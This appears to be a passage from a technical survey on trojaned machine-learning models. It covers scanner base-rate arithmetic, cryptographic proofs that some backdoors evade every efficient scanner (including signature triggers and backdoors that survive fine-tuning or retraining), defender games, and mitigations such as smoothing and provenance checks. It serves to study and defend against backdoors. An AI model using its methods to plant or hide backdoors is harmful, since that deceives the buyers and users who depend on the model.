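If one in 1,000 of a million models is trojaned, a scanner with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 950 of the 1,000 trojaned models and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only about 2% of the flagged models are trojaned. A buyer who can easily find a substitute may still want to reject every flagged model, but a buyer who accused the suppliers would be wrong about 98% of the time.

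Among the 949,100 models that pass, 50 are trojaned, or about one in 19,000. Much of that reassurance comes from the low starting rate. The pass itself divides the odds of a trojan by 19, because

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}=\frac{1}{19}.$$

If a buyer had reason to think one in ten of a supplier's models was trojaned, a model that passed the scan would still have about a one in 170 chance of being trojaned.

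If every attacker adapts to the scanner and detection falls to 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the scanner passes 950 trojaned models and 949,050 clean ones. One in 1,000 passed models is then trojaned, the same proportion as before the scan, so a pass is no evidence that a model is clean.

A few adaptive attackers can do much of this damage. If a tenth of the attackers adapt, the scanner misses 95 of their 100 trojans and 45 of the other 900. About one in 6,800 passed models is then trojaned, and two-thirds of the missed trojans come from adaptive attackers. Raising the detection rate for ordinary trojans from 95% to 99% would improve the figure only to about one in 9,100. Once adaptive attackers are a realistic possibility, a better score on a benchmark of ordinary trojans is a poor guide to the remaining risk.

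### Proofs that some trojans are undetectable

A scan is worthless when the scanner flags trojaned and clean models equally often. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker can cause this with every efficient scanner at once, including those not yet invented.

They compare an honest training procedure, which produces a model $h$, with a malicious one, which produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change how $\tilde h$ classifies an input by altering the input slightly. The trojan is undetectable if, for every scanner $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

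$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=\text{flag}]-\Pr[A(h)=\text{flag}]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. The left-hand side is the gap between $d$ and $f$, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$.

The definition has two versions. Under black-box undetectability, the scanner can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. Under white-box undetectability, it also has the model's complete description, including every weight. The white-box guarantee is stronger because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a scanner with the weights can still run every black-box test.

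Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability for any classifier. Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trojaned model checks each input for a hidden signature, and a valid one acts as the trigger. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

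This trojan defeats trigger inversion even when the scanner has the weights, because without the key, no efficient search can find an input on which the trojaned model differs from the original. But the construction doesn't hide the checker, so someone inspecting the model's structure might notice it, as with TrojanNet's extra branch.

The white-box result covers a much narrower group of networks. They have one hidden layer, and training never changes that layer's random weights. In the main version, the classifier is

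$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the $w_i$. The attacker can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the source of random numbers. Even a scanner that also has the training data can't tell the difference.

The proof relies on the hardness of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a random vector with normally distributed entries. In one case $z$ is an unrelated random number between 0 and 1, and in the other

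$$z=\gamma\,(y\cdot s)+e \pmod 1,$$

where $s$ is a secret vector, $\gamma$ a constant and $e$ a little noise. The task is to tell which case applies. An efficient method would also solve lattice problems that underlie post-quantum encryption. For a second kind of one-hidden-layer network, the proof relies instead on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

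Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a "proof of concept" because in practice developers start from random weights and then train all of them further. They also did not analyse a weakness that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In the main version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so although the trojan is undetectable, it gives its owner no special power over the model.

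### Extensions to larger networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. They use a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are similar in size and behave the same, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. They also extend the method to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text.

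Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models altogether. If obfuscation became common, though, that policy would exclude honest suppliers who might obfuscate to protect trade secrets or private training data.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that holds however much computing power the scanner has. It requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, and later layers that neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences. The total variation distance between trojaned and clean networks is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100-to-1 compression, this is roughly 0.1, which would cap any scanner's AUROC at about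 60%.

This trojan lets the attacker take any input and find a different one that the network treats as almost the same, which could, for example, produce a false match. It doesn't let the attacker choose a label. Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs, but no efficient method can find them. The attacker's advantage is knowing where one set of them is. Most trojaned networks could equally well have come from honest training. Examining the weights can't reveal the main difference, which is what the supplier knows.

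In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that trojans can be planted undetectably in pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. This result comes closest to covering the models that people download. In tests with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and another inversion method, the detection rate averaged 12 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the scanners would therefore detect 17% of trojaned models. If one in 1,000 models was trojaned before scanning, about one in 1,140 of the models that passed would be trojaned.

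The proof compares trojaned classifiers with clean ones that also have random noise in their weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is fair because the noisy classifiers give the same answers as the originals, so a sound scanner has to pass them. But a buyer can reject every classifier with unexplained noise, including clean ones, and the proof doesn't show that the trojaned classifiers look like ordinary ones. The trojaned classifiers were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a buyer who knew the usual accuracy might notice.

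The table summarises what each proof covers.

| Proof | Networks | What the scanner sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest suppliers obfuscate theirs | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
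| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other limits | Weights | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the attacker's advantage |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with noisy clean ones | Weights | Sparse PCA |

### What the proofs leave open

The white-box proofs show that no efficient scanner can be reliable on every kind of network, so a certificate has to state which networks and trojans it covers. None of them shows that an ordinary trained network can hide a trojan from every efficient scanner. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a "substantial gap" between the 2022 proof and modern deep networks, and offers an extension that is only "conjecturally" undetectable.

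The proofs also don't imply that the trojans attackers actually plant are undetectable. Most trojans in scanner tests come from poisoned training data, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that such trojans can't have the kind of secrecy that a digital signature has. Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the attacker trains a model on a sample $S$ of inputs labelled by $V$, and let $h_S(x)=1$ if the trojan fires on $x$. If the trojan fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, then

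$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

A model trojaned by poisoning has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample could learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't plant it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

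Kaneko's result is of limited use to a buyer. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule from labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer with only the model doesn't have. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers used in training or optimises the poisoned inputs with the secret rule in mind. A supplier who trains the model can do all of these.

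### When a defender can win

A defender who sees the triggered input as well as the model is in a better position. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this case as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $F$. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then picks a trojaned function $f^*$ from $F$, which must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

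With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{VC}(F)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(F)$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign two labels in every possible combination. A defender is almost sure to win only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(F)$. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the trojan would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million.

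A rarer trojan is easier to catch because the defence relies on small samples of inputs. The defender labels each sample with the suspect model's own answers and trains a new function on it. If the trojan affects very few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so most of the new functions give the normal answer on the input being checked. The defender rejects that input if the majority disagrees with the suspect model.

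This could take far too long for a real model, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial time. Such a defender can win whenever functions of the given class can be learned efficiently from examples. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general polynomial-size circuits.

Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, are especially easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely. To change the answer on very few inputs, an attacker has to isolate them with many questions, so the defender can count the questions the tree asks about an input and treat an unusually high count as suspicious. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

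The random choice of trigger is a serious restriction. In practice, an attacker usually picks the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that letting the attacker choose it would make an undetectable trojan too easy to plant in their game. Their results therefore don't guarantee that run-time screening works against a real supplier, but they show that it can succeed in cases where judging the model alone can't.

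### Claims that a scan can support

A certificate can describe the scanner's search instead of declaring the model clean. For example, a report on a traffic-sign classifier might state that ten searches for each of 43 labels found no mask smaller than 50 pixels that switched the model's output to that label on 99% of 500 clean pictures. This claim covers only one form of trigger, up to a stated size and at a stated search effort, and another tester can repeat the search.

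A buyer can strengthen such a claim by running the same search on models with known trojans. If a search finds a planted trigger with probability $r$, and only its random starting point varies between runs, then $k$ searches all miss the trigger with probability $(1-r)^k$. Neural Cleanse recovered the planted rectangle in 60% of Liu and colleagues' runs, so five runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time. But if Gradient Shaping had reduced $r$ to nearly zero, more runs would hardly help, so the certificate should also list which known trojans the search could find.

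For a very small family of triggers, a tester can go further and prove that none works. A 4×4 patch in which every pixel is black or white has 65,536 possible patterns and 841 possible positions in a 32×32 picture, which gives about 55 million stamped versions of each picture. A network that classifies 10,000 pictures a second would take about an hour and a half to test them all. Repeating this for a few pictures from each class would rule out every patch in the family that works on all of them.

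Testing every pattern becomes infeasible when each pixel can take any of 256 shades of grey, because the 16-pixel patch then has $256^{16}=2^{128}$ patterns, as many as a strong modern cipher has keys. The tester has to rely on gradient-based search instead, and a failed search doesn't prove that no trigger exists.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

A buyer may not need to know whether a trojan exists if some treatment would remove it anyway. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

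Their idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, a user can pick a random number $u$ and ask the program for

$$(x+u)+(y-u).$$

This takes three calls to the program. If their errors are independent, all three calls are right about 61% of the time. Taking the majority answer over 101 choices of $u$ gives the correct sum about 99% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

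An attacker's errors aren't random, so the method for machine-learning models has to avoid the inputs that the attacker chose. Suppose the true answers are close to a linear function and the buyer wants the answer for a suspicious input $x^*$. The method picks two points, $x$ and $x'$, on a straight line from $x^*$, in such a way that each point by itself is a typical random input. If the points lie at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the estimate is

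$$\hat f(x^*)=\frac{r'f(x)-r f(x')}{r'-r}.$$

The model $f$ never receives $x^*$ as input. A trojan that affects few inputs will rarely change the output at either point, and taking the median of many such estimates removes the effect of the occasional bad one.

The corrected answers are guaranteed to stay close to those of a clean reference model that the defender defines, even if the supplier was dishonest and the model contained a trojan. The guarantee requires the buyer to check that the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the true answers to follow a simple enough rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for near-linear and near-polynomial functions, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

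Photographs of traffic signs don't fit these descriptions, since a sign's class is far from a linear function of its pixels. The basic linear method also needs a very accurate model. To keep the corrected answer within 0.1 when each input has 1,000 numbers, the model must be within 0.000005 of the linear function on most inputs. An improved version relaxes this accuracy requirement if the noise in the true answers isn't malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

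Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to an image classifier. It averages the model's answers over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, so a small change to the input can't have much effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) shows that this can neutralise trojans whose trigger changes the input by less than a known amount. An attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on clean inputs.

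Fine-tuning is another common treatment, but it isn't guaranteed to remove a trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under ordinary gradient-based training. A buyer might notice that the weights never change, but more training wouldn't remove the trojan. Replacing the weights doesn't always work either. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reset every weight and retrained on clean data. A trojan built into the network's structure kept an ASR of 96.2%, while an ordinary BadNets trojan fell below 2%.

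### TrojAI's advice to buyers

TrojAI's final report, by Reese and colleagues, recommends treating a scan as one safeguard among several. It advises organisations to have a dedicated red team (people who attack a system to test it) or a certification body examine models before critical use. It also recommends sourcing training data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs at run time, maintaining ordinary cybersecurity, and continuously monitoring for odd behaviour.

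Checks on a model's origin are valuable because they reduce $\pi$, the chance that the model was trojaned. If choosing suppliers more carefully lowers that chance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the buyer's risk falls tenfold, even if no scanner can detect the trojan.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer who only rents computing power could demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The buyer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, since their white-box trojan can be planted by tampering with those alone. This doesn't work when the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise and can't specify the training procedure in advance.

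One possible run-time filter is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations. Reese and colleagues trained probes to detect when a trojan was active. Across the trojans in 40 models, the best probe for each trojan had a median AUROC of 99.3%. But they trained the probes on inputs containing the known trigger, so a buyer could build one only after discovering an attack, to stop it from happening again.

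In TrojAI's tests, combining detectors improved results on the main test data, but less consistently on data the evaluators had held back. Combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team.

None of these measures brings the risk to zero. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem and warn that a repaired model may still have weaknesses. They leave cryptographically secure trojans to future research. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from their proofs that with any classifier from an untrusted supplier, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed". A remaining chance of one in 19,000 may be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs. For one that controls part of a power grid, Reese and colleagues advise assessing the risk before deployment and putting safeguards around the model,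 even if it has passed every scan.
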